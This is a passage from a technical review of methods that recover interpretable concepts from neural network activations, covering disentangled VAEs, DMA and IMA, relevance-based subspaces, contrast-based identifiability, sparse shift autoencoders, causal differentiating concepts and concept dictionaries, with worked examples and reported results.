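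A better explanation for the improvement is that the penalty removes arrows that the task doesn't need. The classification loss counteracts the shrinking of relevant weights but not of irrelevant ones. This fits the results on dSprites, where the rate of wrongly included factors fell from 0.23 to 0.13. The rate of missed factors also fell, from 0.17 to 0.09, perhaps because the relevant weights stood out more clearly once the others had shrunk.

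### Accuracy against disentanglement

Sinha and colleagues measured disentanglement with the maximal information coefficient (MIC). To calculate it for a coordinate and a true factor, one sorts the values of each into bins and computes

MIC = max [ I(X; Y) / log₂ min(|X|, |Y|) ],

where I is the mutual information in bits, |X| and |Y| are the numbers of bins, and the maximum is over different ways of choosing the bins. For example, suppose there are four equally common horizontal positions and four bins for the coordinate. If the coordinate reveals the exact position, it carries 2 bits out of a possible 2, giving a ratio of 1. If it reveals only left or right, it carries 1 bit and this choice of bins gives 0.5.

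The model scored 0.77 on dSprites and 0.67 on Shapes3D. A plain β-VAE scored 0.48 and 0.41, but a β-VAE with factor labels scored 0.91 and 0.80, and a version with extra noise did slightly better. The model's advantage over the plain β-VAE therefore mostly reflects the value of the labels. Learning the concepts made the factors noticeably worse than in the labelled models, although Sinha and colleagues call the drop slight.

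The weight on the classification loss, δ, controls this trade-off. Raising it made the classifier very accurate but sharply reduced the MIC. One likely reason is that the encoder can drop details irrelevant to the task, as in the networks that Kazhdan and colleagues trained. For "heart on the left", it can also help the classifier by adding a prediction of the label to the shape coordinate, which then depends on position as well as shape.

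This is a problem for the claim that the factors stay fixed while the concepts change with the task. The learned coordinates differ between tasks because the task's loss also trains the encoder, even though the generating process is the same. For the first 10 of 50 rounds of training, the researchers left A and the concept weights unchanged so that the VAE could learn the factors first, then trained everything together. Freezing the encoder after those 10 rounds would have kept the learned factors the same for every task, but it might have reduced accuracy.

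### An "arbitrary number" of concepts

Sinha and colleagues claim in both papers that their method extends to any number of concepts. Their experiments on the model with the matrix A do not test this, because both datasets have six factors, one of which never varies in dSprites, and the model always has six concepts. The number of concepts equals the number of factors because the loss uses the inverse of A, and only a square matrix has an ordinary inverse.

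The researchers say that this is not essential, but they also argue that a dataset never needs more concepts than factors, because concepts are combinations of factors. That doesn't follow, because six factors give 15 possible pairs and 20 triples, and many of these can produce several concepts, such as "heart on the left" and "ellipse on the right". The nine dSprites tasks alone involve nine different combinations. Six concepts may be enough for any one of these tasks, but each new task needs another round of training.

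The method also needs a label for every factor, which limits its use outside simulated data. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a cheaper source of labels that had become standard when human labels were unavailable. A language model proposes concepts relevant to the task, and a model trained on images and text estimates which of them appear in each image. This could supply CoLiDR's concept labels. It is less suitable for the later model, because a language model can suggest properties that people would mention but can't identify the variables that generated the photographs.

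The main tables for the later model compare it only with variants of the β-VAE and with versions of itself. They omit CausalVAE, whose treatment of noise the model borrows, and CLAP, which Sinha and colleagues describe as perhaps the closest approach. It is therefore unclear whether the matrix finds relevant factors better than other causal methods. CoLiDR provides better evidence about scale, since it handled dozens of attributes at once, but its 36 per cent error rate on the animal photographs shows that it did not recognise them reliably.

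Taeb and colleagues make the more modest claim that the user doesn't need to know the number of concepts in advance. Their experiments support this on a small scale, since CLAP had 10 core coordinates available and used only the two or three it needed. The theorem sets no upper limit on the number of concepts, but more concepts require labels that affect all of them in different ways. The tests with known factors included at most three.

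## Separating concepts inside an already trained network

CLAP and CoLiDR, like the VAEs they build on, require training a new generative model. An existing classifier may also contain the factors, but mixed across its activations. If so, separating them would only require choosing better axes for one layer.

Mixed axes can mislead a person who reads an explanation. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, describe an image classifier, ResNet50, that labelled a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern. They treated neurons in its last layer as concepts and described each in a few words. The neuron with the largest contribution, 0.46, had the description "candles, burning, flame, fire, fires". It also responds to very dark images, and most jack-o'-lantern photographs have dark backgrounds, so the network may have relied on darkness.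 In that case, the remedy is to add daytime photographs of jack-o'-lanterns. A person who read only the description would probably conclude that the network had mistaken the red light for a flame, and might never try this. Leemann and colleagues inferred the role of darkness by looking at images. Brightening the background and running the network again would have been a more direct test.

### What counts as recovering the factors

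Suppose that K factors z generate an image, and that a trained network f turns the image into K activations e. A discovery method returns a matrix M, in which each row is a concept direction. Leemann and colleagues say that the method identifies the factors if it guarantees

Me = PSz for every z,

where P reorders the factors and S multiplies each one by a non-zero number. This is the usual standard of identifiability, applied to a network that the user cannot change. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives a practical reason to be this strict: *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) explains that matching learned concepts to human labels after training works only if each learned concept corresponds to a single true one.

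A suitable M exists only if the network stores the factors linearly, so that e = Dz for some invertible matrix D. Finding M is difficult because z and D are unknown.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. It recovers the factors if they are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie along perpendicular directions in the layer. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers them for any invertible D if they are independent and at most one is normally distributed.

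Both methods fail when the factors are correlated, because both return uncorrelated components. Suppose a layer stores position in one activation, z₁, and size in another, z₂, each with variance 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.7. These activations are already disentangled, but PCA rotates the axes by 45 degrees and returns (z₁ + z₂)/√2, which has variance 1.7, and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which has variance 0.3.

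### Using each factor's effect on the pixels

Leemann and colleagues propose two alternatives that assume nothing about how the factors are distributed. Both depend on which pixels each factor changes. In a picture of a bird, for instance, one factor may affect only the wings and another only the head.

Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) assumes that small changes to different factors never affect the same pixel of an image, though the affected regions can move from one image to the next. Since the generator is unknown, the method uses the gradients of the network's activations with respect to the pixels, which form a matrix J. For these gradients to match the generator's effects, the network must encode the factors linearly and not respond to any small change to the image that no factor could produce. Leemann and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, any matrix M that makes the rows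 of MJ disjoint for even one image recovers the factors, however strongly they are correlated.

For example, a layer with two activations might have gradients (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) with respect to a four-pixel image. Half their sum is (1, 1, 0, 0) and half their difference is (0, 0, 1, 1). These new directions respond to different pixels, so they correspond to the two factors.

Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) only requires the factors' effects to be orthogonal, meaning that their pixel-by-pixel products add up to zero. The colour and position of one object can meet this requirement even though they affect many of the same pixels. But the two mixed gradients in the example are also orthogonal (1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0), so IMA can't rule out the mixture from that image alone. It needs a second image in which the factors' relative strengths are different. If the second factor's gradient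 is twice as large there, the mixed gradients become (1, 1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, −2, −2). Their products add up to −6, which rules out the mixture.

The algorithm computes J for a collection of images and starts with M equal to the identity matrix. Gradient descent then adjusts M to minimise the average of

‖NNᵀ − I‖²,

where N is MJ with every entry made positive and every row rescaled to length 1. The off-diagonal entries of NNᵀ measure how much the pixels for two directions overlap. IMA uses the same procedure but keeps the signs.

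### Tests with correlated factors

Leemann and colleagues first tested the theory on two artificial datasets. In the first, three bars change brightness and a fourth moves, which satisfies DMA's condition but not IMA's requirement that relative strengths vary. DMA scored 1.00 and IMA 0.24, where 1 means that each direction predicts exactly one factor and vice versa. In the second, a single bar changes colour, width and position, and IMA scored 1.00 and DMA 0.26.

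They then trained four kinds of VAE on Shapes3D, each time with one of three pairs of factors correlated, and applied every method to the finished encoders. They also trained a classifier with a six-dimensional layer to sort the same images into eight classes based on four yes-or-no properties.

| Directions | β-VAE, floor and wall colour correlated | Average over 12 VAE settings | Classifier, no correlation | Classifier, correlated |
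|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original axes | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| PCA | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| ICA | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| IMA | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| DMA | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

DMA did best in 11 of the 12 VAE settings. Its largest improvement over the original axes was 29 per cent (first column), and the average gain was much smaller. These scores cover all six factors, but only two, floor and wall colour, were correlated. On those two alone, DMA raised the β-VAE's score from 0.58 to 0.87.

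In another test, Leemann and colleagues gave the factors normal distributions and varied the correlation between the two colours. DMA and IMA consistently scored about 0.145 higher than the β-VAE up to a correlation of 0.85, but this advantage disappeared at higher correlations. The β-VAE may have merged the two colours by that point, in which case no choice of axes could separate them.

The classifier results matter most for explaining existing networks, and they are less encouraging. ICA scored far higher than DMA when the factors were independent. DMA scored highest when they were correlated, but its score of 0.39 means its directions were still badly mixed. Users who don't know the factors can't check whether they are correlated, so they have little basis for choosing between the two methods. On photographs of a real robot arm, DMA or IMA improved on the original axes in only 7 of 12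 VAE settings. Leemann and colleagues attribute the low scores there to poorly trained VAEs, which blurred the arm in their reconstructions.

### Choosing directions by their relevance

DMA can return a factor that the classifier ignores, because its conditions don't involve the classifier's output. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, instead look for the parts of a layer that contribute most to a prediction. They start with an attribution method, which divides the score for a class among the layer's neurons. If neuron j has activation a_j and receives a share R_j, then c_j = R_j/a_j is its contribution per unit of activation. For a subspace whose perpendicular unit directions form the columns of U, the relevance is

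R = (Uᵀa) · (Uᵀc).

Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the subspace with the highest average relevance over images of one class. If the context vector c equals the activation vector a, PRCA reduces to PCA without subtracting the mean.

For example, suppose a layer has two activations. Across images of dogs, the first tracks brightness and has mean 0 and variance 100, while the second detects fur and always equals 1. If the score for "dog" is the second activation, c is (0, 1). PCA finds brightness because it varies most, and PRCA finds fur.

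Real networks show a similar gap. In the image classifier VGG16, across 50 classes of photographs, the top PCA direction had an average relevance of 1.81, compared with 13.63 for PRCA. The whole layer's relevance was lower than PRCA's, at 11.47, because some directions count against the class. PRCA is designed to maximise relevance, so a fairer test is to remove the image patches that each method ranks as most relevant and measure how quickly the class score falls. On this test, where lower is better, PRCA scored 5.36 and PCA 7.92. In ResNet18, the two were almost equal, at 3.80 for PRCA and 3.89 for PCA.

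A related method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides the layer into several subspaces. It favours subspaces that are highly relevant to some images and balances the total relevance among them. For the class "basketball", four subspaces highlighted the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. Chormai and colleagues chose these names by looking at heatmaps. Subspaces score better on their patch-removal test when they highlight different regions, so the test can't show whether a method has separated concepts that share a region, such as the ball's colour and shape.

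Chormai and colleagues provide stronger evidence by testing a known flaw in VGG16, in which watermarks in Chinese characters raise the score for the class "carton". One of the four subspaces they found for "carton" responded mainly to the watermarks. When they added watermarks to a quarter of the images from other, similar classes, accuracy fell from about 82 to 76 per cent. Subtracting that subspace's above-average relevance from the "carton" score recovered 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer on watermarked images recovered 4.8 points, but that requires the user to know about the problem and create such images.

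A PRCA direction, like O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' α, can combine position and size when the class score depends on both. DMA could separate the two if its conditions held, but it wouldn't show that the classifier uses them together.

### When a classifier stores factors linearly

No linear method can separate factors that a network stores in a strongly nonlinear form. In one of Leemann and colleagues' VAEs, none of the methods they compared separated shape from size, and they suspect the VAE stored those two factors in this form.

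Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, work out when supervised training should produce a linear form. They assume that the true class probabilities are softmax(Wz). In other words, each class has a score that is a weighted sum of the factors, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Let n′ be the number of independent combinations of factors that affect these probabilities, and let m be the number of dimensions in the layer that feeds the classifier's final linear step. If m is at least n′, every classifier with the lowest possible loss has activations of the form

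h(z) = Az + ν(z),

where the final step ignores ν. To match the true probabilities, the classifier must match the logarithm of the ratio between any two of them. That logarithm is linear in the factors and also linear in the activations, so the part of the activations that affects predictions must be linear in the factors.

If m is smaller than n′, the layer is too narrow to match all the probabilities, and the best encoder is generally nonlinear. Zhou and Klindt tested this with n′ = 8 and layers of 2 to 10 dimensions. Below eight dimensions, a nonlinear encoder always fitted the probabilities better than a linear one. At eight and ten dimensions, both encoders fitted them almost perfectly.

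This guarantee is narrower than what DMA needs. Since probabilities sum to 1, n′ is at most one less than the number of classes. For a network that only distinguishes hearts from other shapes, the theorem therefore covers only one combination of factors, and the network may discard the rest or store them nonlinearly. The matrix A can also mix the factors in any way, so a linear layer still needs unmixing.

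Zhou and Klindt prove that each neuron encodes exactly one factor under much stricter conditions. The conditions include having as many neurons as factors, no negative values in either, and training that favours small activations. In simulations with five factors, the average correlation between neurons and their matching factors was 0.994. It was 0.968 when the factors had a correlation of 0.5 within each class, 0.770 when a tenth of the factor values had their signs flipped, and 0.049 when half did.

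### Thirty directions in 512 dimensions

In their largest search, Leemann and colleagues looked for 30 directions in a 512-dimensional layer of a network that recognises 200 species of bird. One direction ran from black birds to white ones. Nobody knows the true factors for these photographs, so the researchers compared each direction with 312 annotated attributes and kept the best match. The average rank correlation was 0.56 for DMA, 0.44 for PCA and 0.39 for ICA. ConceptSHAP, used here to discover concepts, reached 0.55, a difference from DMA about as large as the variation between runs.

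The experiment doesn't establish 30 separate concepts, because picking the best of 312 attributes raises every method's score and several directions can match the same attribute. The DMA theorem doesn't directly cover the experiment either, because it assumes that the layer has exactly as many dimensions as factors. The Shapes3D tests had six known factors. Chormai and colleagues tried up to 16 subspaces, but the factors weren't known, as in this experiment. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) extends component analysis to language models and evaluates it on 27 pairs of concepts, but its simulation with known factors has only five.

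Linear unmixing cannot recover more factors than the layer has dimensions. If a 512-dimensional layer stored 513 factors linearly, some combined change to the factors would leave every activation the same, so no matrix M could detect it. Chormai and colleagues' perpendicular subspaces have the same limit.

A nonlinear decoder can recover more factors than the layer has dimensions if only a few are active at a time. Zhou and Klindt compressed 16 factors into eight numbers and recovered them almost perfectly with a decoder that was told how the factors had been mixed and searched for solutions with few active factors. A version that had to learn the mixing from the activations reached a correlation of about 0.86 when one factor was active at a time, and did notably worse with two or three. Overcomplete dictionaries, which have more entries than the layer has dimensions, also rely on this kind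 of sparsity.

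## Finding concepts from contrasts between datasets or prompts

A photograph may depend on hundreds of factors, but someone explaining a network usually cares about only a few. Some methods therefore use a contrast in the data to single out certain concepts, and guarantee recovery of only those. The contrast may be between an image collection and a filtered subset of it, between the two texts in a pair, or between prompts that a language model answers differently.

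### A concept as a weighted sum of factors

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, start from the usual model, in which a list of factors z produces an observation x = f(z). They define a concept as a linear map A that acts on the factors. An observation satisfies the concept with value b if

Az = b.

The simplest kind of concept, called an atom, is a single weighted sum a · z. Other concepts combine several atoms. For example, "small dark red objects" combines a low value for size with a high value for redness.

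Suppose that images have four factors, each measured relative to its average: horizontal position, vertical position, width and height. One concept is horizontal position, with a₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0), and the other is overall size, with a₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1). An object with z = (−1, 2, 0.5, −1.5) has a horizontal position of −1 and a size of −1. So does an object with z = (−1, 0, −0.5, −0.5), although its vertical position and proportions are different. To recover the two concepts, a method only has to compute these two numbers from an image. It doesn't have to separate width from height or find the vertical position.

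The data consist of an original collection and several filtered versions of it. A filter for one atom keeps mostly images whose value is close to a target b, so that

p_b(z) ∝ p(z) exp(−(a · z − b)² / 2σ²).

The filter is noisy because people apply concepts loosely. A filter for several atoms multiplies one such exponential term for each.

In the example, let h be horizontal position, s be size and σ be 1. One filtered dataset favours objects on the left (h near −1), another favours small objects (s near −1), and the last favours objects that are both on the right and large (h and s near 1). For any image, we can ask how much more common it is in a filtered dataset than in the original collection. The logarithms of these ratios are

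r₁ = −½(h + 1)² + constant,
r₂ = −½(s + 1)² + constant,
r₃ = −½(h − 1)² − ½(s − 1)² + constant.

On its own, r₁ shows how far h is from −1 but not on which side. In r₁ + r₂ − r₃, the squares cancel and leave −2h − 2s plus a constant, which distinguishes left from right and small from large. If the last dataset had favoured small objects on the left, with the same targets as the other two, this sum would be the same for every image and the guarantee would not apply.

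The theorem extends this argument to n atoms. It requires f to be one-to-one and differentiable, the atoms to be linearly independent, and every filter to have normal noise with the same σ. The filters must also differ enough. For example, for any two atoms, some dataset must filter on one and not the other. Under these conditions, the data determine the value of each atom up to reordering, rescaling and a constant shift, even without labels for which atoms each filter used.

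Finding n concepts this way typically takes n + 1 filtered datasets plus the original, or n + 2 in all. Causal representation learning, which tries to recover all the causal factors, usually needs about as many datasets as there are factors. Rajendran and colleagues give the example of five concepts in data with 1,000 factors, where the concept-based approach needs 7 datasets and causal representation learning needs roughly 1,000. Adapting the earlier theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues to this setting would take 2n + 1 datasets, or 11 in this example. The conference version, *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (2024), acknowledges the trade-off that the user gets a chosen set of concepts instead of the true factors.

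The factors in the original collection may be correlated in any way, so most of its cats can be brown. If the filter responds only to how cat-like an animal is, the ratio between the filtered and original collections depends only on that too, and a classifier that learns the ratio exactly will ignore colour. But a volunteer doing the filtering may prefer brown cats, and then the ratio depends on colour as well.

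Rajendran and colleagues tested the theory by training a network to distinguish each filtered dataset from the original, with a final layer of the same form as the expressions for r above. On synthetic data, they recovered two concepts from three factors, three from four, and four from eight. The average correlation between true and estimated concepts ranged from 0.86 to 0.98. The largest problem needed six datasets, compared with about eight for full recovery. The reduction from 1,000 datasets to 7 has been calculated but not tested.

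Rajendran and colleagues also applied the framework to steering, which means changing a language model's activations to change its output. An existing method, Inference-Time Intervention, takes true and false answers to the same questions, averages the differences between their activations, and adds the result to the model's activations as it runs. They explain that averaging works because, if the pairs are varied enough, their other differences cancel and only the direction for truth remains. They then gave more weight to pairs that resemble the question being asked. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model chose the right answer 25.7 per cent of the time without steering, 28.8 per cent with the plain average and 29.5 per cent with the weighted one. The weighted version also moved the model's predictions further from the original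 (a KL divergence of 0.41, compared with 0.27). This experiment used labelled pairs and a single concept, so it doesn't test the theorem.

### Pairs that differ in several unknown ways

The averaging method needs pairs that all change the same known concept. *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) introduces the sparse shift autoencoder for pairs that are easier to collect, such as a social media post and a reply, which may differ in several ways that nobody has listed. The model learns from the difference δ between the activations for the two texts.

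The method assumes that activations are a linear function of the concepts. Concepts with the same value in both texts then cancel out of δ, so the model only has to account for the ones that changed. Linear unmixing otherwise fails when a layer holds more concepts than it has dimensions. With this method, the layer can hold any number of concepts, provided that the number that ever change within a pair does not exceed the number of dimensions.

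An encoder r turns δ into a code, and a decoder q rebuilds δ from the code. Both are linear apart from an added constant. Training solves

minimise E‖δ − q(r(δ))‖² subject to E‖r(δ)‖₀ ≤ β,

where ‖r(δ)‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries in the code. In practice Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of the absolute values, because gradient methods can't handle a count. After training, each column of the decoder is a steering vector, and adding it to a text's activations should change one concept.

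Without the limit, the method recovers the concepts only up to a linear mixture, so each steering vector could change all of them. The limit helps because mixing the concepts adds non-zero entries to the codes. Suppose the texts differ only in language in a third of the pairs, only in the gender of the person described in another third, and in both, by varying amounts, in the rest. With one axis for language and one for gender, the average code has (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33 non-zero entries. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, even a single change affects both coordinates. Every code then has two non-zero entries, so a limit of β = 1.33 rules out the rotated axes.

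The general condition is that, for each concept, every other concept must change in at least one of the pairs that leave the first unchanged. If language and gender always change together, but by independent amounts, almost any two axes give two non-zero entries, so the limit on non-zero entries doesn't determine which axes are right. If they always change in the same proportion, a single coordinate can describe both, and the method will return one merged concept.

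A milder failure is perhaps more likely in practice. Suppose that gender sometimes changes alone but language never changes without gender. The method then learns the correct vector for gender, but the vector for language can include any amount of gender without making the codes less sparse. A user who tries to translate a text with the language vector may therefore also change a man in the text to a woman.

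The size of the changes also matters. Joshi and colleagues require the shifts to vary continuously, and they note that a finite set of possible shifts breaks this assumption. For example, suppose a third of the pairs change only language, by exactly (1, 0), a third change only gender, by exactly (0, 1), and a third change both, by exactly (1, 1). With "language" and "gender" as the two axes, a shift has 1.33 nonzero entries on average. Using "language" and "both together" gives the same average, since only the pure change of gender needs two entries, so the average can't show which axes are correct. The continuity requirement is restrictive in practice because many concepts that people name are either on or off.

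### How well the shifts recovered concepts

On synthetic data that met all the assumptions, Joshi and colleagues recovered ten concepts with an average correlation of 0.993, compared with 0.769 for a plain linear autoencoder. As many as seven of the ten concepts changed at once, so a "sparse" change can involve more than one or two concepts.

The language tests used 100 to 200 word pairs per dataset, such as "king" and "queen" or an English word and its French translation, with activations taken from the last layer of the small language model Gemma 2. The correlation was 0.91 when only language changed, 0.90 when only gender changed, and 0.89 when either or both could change. A linear probe trained with labels scored slightly lower in each case. The method outperformed ordinary sparse autoencoders by the most when the concepts were correlated. The theorem does not strictly cover on-or-off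 contrasts like these, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from its assumptions.

The results on existing text datasets were weaker. For truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal, and gender in short biographies, the correlations were between 0.62 and 0.82, while the probe scored between 0.78 and 1.00. Joshi and colleagues chose their training settings by checking how well runs with different random seeds agreed, which requires no labels.

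In a steering test, the researchers added the vector that best matched gender to Gemma's activations while it continued sentences about male-dominated professions. Female pronouns appeared at lower steering strengths than with a standard sparse autoencoder. But some continuations suggest that the vector promotes particular words as well as the idea of a woman. At the highest strength, one continuation of "The physicist worked late in the laboratory to" began with "herself". This is unsurprising because they added the vector at the last layer, just before the model predicts its next word.

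Successful steering is also weak evidence that a vector is the concept's direction. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that large families of different interventions produce the same behaviour, so inputs and outputs alone cannot identify a steering vector. In its experiments, orthogonal perturbations achieved 95 to 100 per cent of the original effect. The paper lists assumptions that can restore identifiability, including testing across several environments and sparsity, which sparse shift autoencoders rely on.

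### Starting from the model's behaviour

A sparse shift autoencoder finds whatever varies within the pairs, including concepts that don't affect the behaviour a user wants to explain. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) starts from the behaviour instead.

The running example is a language model that reads a short biography and predicts whether the person earns a six-figure salary. Suppose it usually answers yes for lawyers and doctors and no for painters and teachers. For accountants and lecturers, who have medium incomes, it answers yes more often if the person is a man. Two concepts, occupation and gender, then explain its four classes of behaviour: high-income occupations, men with medium-income occupations, women with medium-income occupations, and low-income occupations.

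A causal differentiating concept is one that has to change to move an example from one class to another. More exactly, a concept differentiates two classes if copying its value from an example in one class to an example in the other moves the second example into the first class for at least some pairs, and copying any other single concept never does. For example, gender differentiates male from female accountants. Occupation differentiates lawyers from painters, because swapping their genders would not change the model's answers. The main assumption is that every concept differentiates at least one pair of classes.

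Goyal and colleagues train a small network to compress the language model's last-layer activations into a short code. One of its two training objectives is to predict the behaviour class from the code with a log-linear classifier. If the true class probabilities are also log-linear in the concepts, and there are more classes than concepts, this objective recovers the concepts up to a linear mixture and a shift. A single dimension of the code could therefore still combine gender and occupation.

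The other objective is contrastive and removes the mixture. For each pair of classes, the method guesses a shift δ̂ that changes only one coordinate. It then samples examples from both classes and looks for two whose codes differ by almost exactly that shift, minimising

‖τ(x′) − τ(x) − δ̂‖²

over the sampled pairs, where τ(x) is the code for prompt x. A constraint makes the guessed shifts cover every coordinate. Nobody has to write a second biography in which only the gender is different, because the method searches the existing ones for two that are close to such a pair. With diagonal axes, the codes of a male and a female accountant would differ in both coordinates, so a shift along one coordinate could not connect them. Goyal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the two objectives together determine the concepts up to reordering and rescaling.

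They first tested the method on synthetic data generated from two or three factors by both linear and nonlinear functions. The average correlation with the true factors was between 0.89 and 0.99, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for two baselines without the contrastive objective. Almost every code, including the baselines', contained all the information about the factors. The baselines scored lower because they mixed that information across coordinates.

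The semi-synthetic test used 20,000 real biographies with known gender and occupation but simulated the yes-or-no behaviour. The disentanglement score below is 1 if each coordinate carries information about only one factor.

| Language model | Correlation, full method | Correlation, no contrastive objective | Disentanglement, full method | Disentanglement, no contrastive objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
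| DistilBERT | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.05 |

The contrastive objective clearly matters. However, Goyal and colleagues chose the size of the added network by its disentanglement score on validation data, which requires knowing the true factors, so a user trying to discover unknown concepts couldn't do this. Because the researchers simulated the behaviour, the test shows that one can separate gender from occupation in a model's activations, but not that these models use gender when they judge incomes.

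Goyal and colleagues tested real behaviour in a case study of when a language model refuses requests. They collected harmful prompts, harmless prompts, and prompts that only sound harmful, and divided them into three classes by how likely Llama-3.1-8B was to refuse. They then learned a code with two coordinates. The method was not given the kind of each prompt, but the three kinds formed separate groups that lined up with the axes. Without the contrastive objective, the groups were still distinct but lay diagonally to the axes. Results were similar for Qwen-7B.

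Goyal and colleagues interpret one coordinate as harmfulness and the other as topic, based on a plot. They did not test whether changing either coordinate inside the model makes it refuse more or less often, so the evidence is still at the association level of Pearl's ladder. Naming the method "causal" assumes that the two recovered concepts are the ones through which a prompt affects refusal.

### Do real data meet the assumptions?

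Joshi and colleagues argue in *Position* that the practical question for all these guarantees is whether their assumptions hold where people use the method. The guarantees rest on quite different assumptions.

| Method | What the data must contain | Concepts allowed in theory | Most concepts in synthetic tests | Most concepts in text tests with known labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered datasets (Rajendran and colleagues) | Filters that respond only to the chosen concepts | n for every n + 2 datasets | 4 | 1 |
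| Sparse shifts (Joshi and colleagues) | Pairs that leave each concept unchanged while others change | As many as the layer has dimensions | 10 | 2 |
| Differentiating concepts (Goyal and colleagues) | Classes of behaviour that differ in a single concept | One fewer than the number of classes | 3 | 2 |

The exact filters that Rajendran and colleagues describe are probably rare. Someone selecting red objects usually keeps everything that is red enough, whereas the theorem assumes a filter that favours a particular degree of redness and rejects anything redder. People building a dataset also tend to select for several things without noticing. A simulator can apply the right filter, but its factors are already known.

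The condition on pairs is easier to satisfy, because a user can collect more varied pairs until every concept has changed without the others. Joshi and colleagues suggest pairing prompts at random, which is the easiest way to collect data but makes the condition harder to satisfy, because two random texts can differ in almost anything. Nearly every concept would then count as varying, and they estimate that there are far more concepts than dimensions, which breaks the assumption behind the guarantee. Hardly any random pairs would leave a property such as length unchanged. Pairs from a narrower source, such as edited versions of the same text, fit the theory better but take more work to collect.

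Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is difficult to verify. It also excludes some very simple behaviour. For example, a network that picks out hearts on the left will switch from "yes" to "no" if the heart becomes a square or moves to the right. Since either change is enough, neither is necessary, so by the definition neither shape nor position differentiates the two classes. Any rule that requires two conditions at once has this problem. Language models may well follow such rules, for instance by refusing a request only if it is both harmful and specific.

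This theory requires more classes than concepts, so researchers can also find at most one concept from a behaviour with two outcomes. They can split the outcomes more finely, as Goyal and colleagues did by dividing the probability of refusal into three ranges, but the number of concepts they can find then depends partly on how many classes they choose to create.

The theory for sparse shifts allows the most concepts to vary. Joshi and colleagues put the typical number of dimensions at around 1,000, so that many concepts could vary. The experiments in their main text vary one or two. In an appendix, they mention a dataset with 135 varying concepts, at most three per pair. They describe the code there as reasonably disentangled, but they leave this dataset out of the main comparison.

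The theorem also assumes that the code has exactly one coordinate for each varying concept, but nobody knows how many concepts vary in real text. In one test, Joshi and colleagues gave the code more coordinates than there were concepts. The correlation on word pairs fell from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76, but steering became more accurate. They could not tell whether the wider codes had mixed the concepts or whether the correlation score was a poor measure of what the codes had learned.

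## Factorising activations into large dictionaries

Sparse shift autoencoders need pairs of texts, but other methods can find candidate concepts in ordinary activations. These methods have produced lists of up to millions of candidates.

### From image segments to factorisation

In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues introduced ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations), an early method of this kind for images. ACE cuts photographs of one class, such as police vans, into segments of several sizes and passes each segment through the network. It groups segments with similar activations and discards the outliers. Each remaining group, which might contain wheels or lettering, is a candidate concept, and a TCAV score measures its influence on the class prediction. The user only has to inspect and name the groups. But a segment can belong to only one group, so ACE can't describe a segment as both round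 and red.

ICE, from 2021, allows such combinations by replacing groups with sums. Near its output, an image classifier often computes a list of non-negative activations for each location in the image. ICE stacks these lists, taken from many images of one class, into a matrix Z. It then looks for two smaller non-negative matrices, H and U, that minimise

‖Z − HᵀU‖².

Each row of U is a concept direction, and H contains the strength of each concept at each location. The user chooses the number of concepts. To calculate how much a concept adds to the class score, ICE multiplies its average strength in the image by a weight, which is the dot product of the concept's direction and the classifier's weights. For example, if the direction is (2, 0, 1) and the classifier's weights are (1, −1, 2), the concept's weight is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. If the concept's average strength is 0.5, it adds 2 to the score.

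In their September 2026 framework, Kůr and colleagues describe ICE and many similar methods as an encoder, which turns activations into concept values, and a decoder, which turns the values back into activations. This makes it possible to ask how much a list of concepts leaves out. The reconstruction error is the typical distance between the original and the decoded activations. The fidelity error is the typical change in the network's output when the later layers receive the decoded activations instead. The model completeness error is the smallest error any predictor could achieve from the concept values alone. Kůr and colleagues prove that

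model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error,

where L is the most that the later layers can magnify a difference in their input. If the reconstruction error is 0.1 and L is 5, some predictor can recover the network's output from the concepts with an error of at most 0.5. For a deep stack of layers, L may be so large that the bound says little. In ICE, where the decoder and the remaining layers are linear, the concepts' contributions and the classifier's constant term also add up exactly to the score for the decoded activations.

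Measuring completeness can show that a concept is missing, but a complete set of concepts isn't necessarily meaningful. Treating every neuron as a concept gives zero reconstruction error, and so does using any rotation of the neurons' axes.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

ICE explains one class at a time, usually with a small number of directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns one dictionary for all of a layer's activations. Its encoder and decoder are

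f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),
x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec,

where x is the activation vector and σ is a function that sets most of the code f(x) to zero. Each number in the code is a feature, and each column of W_dec is the dictionary entry that the decoder adds when that feature is active. In the original version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the sum of the code's absolute values.

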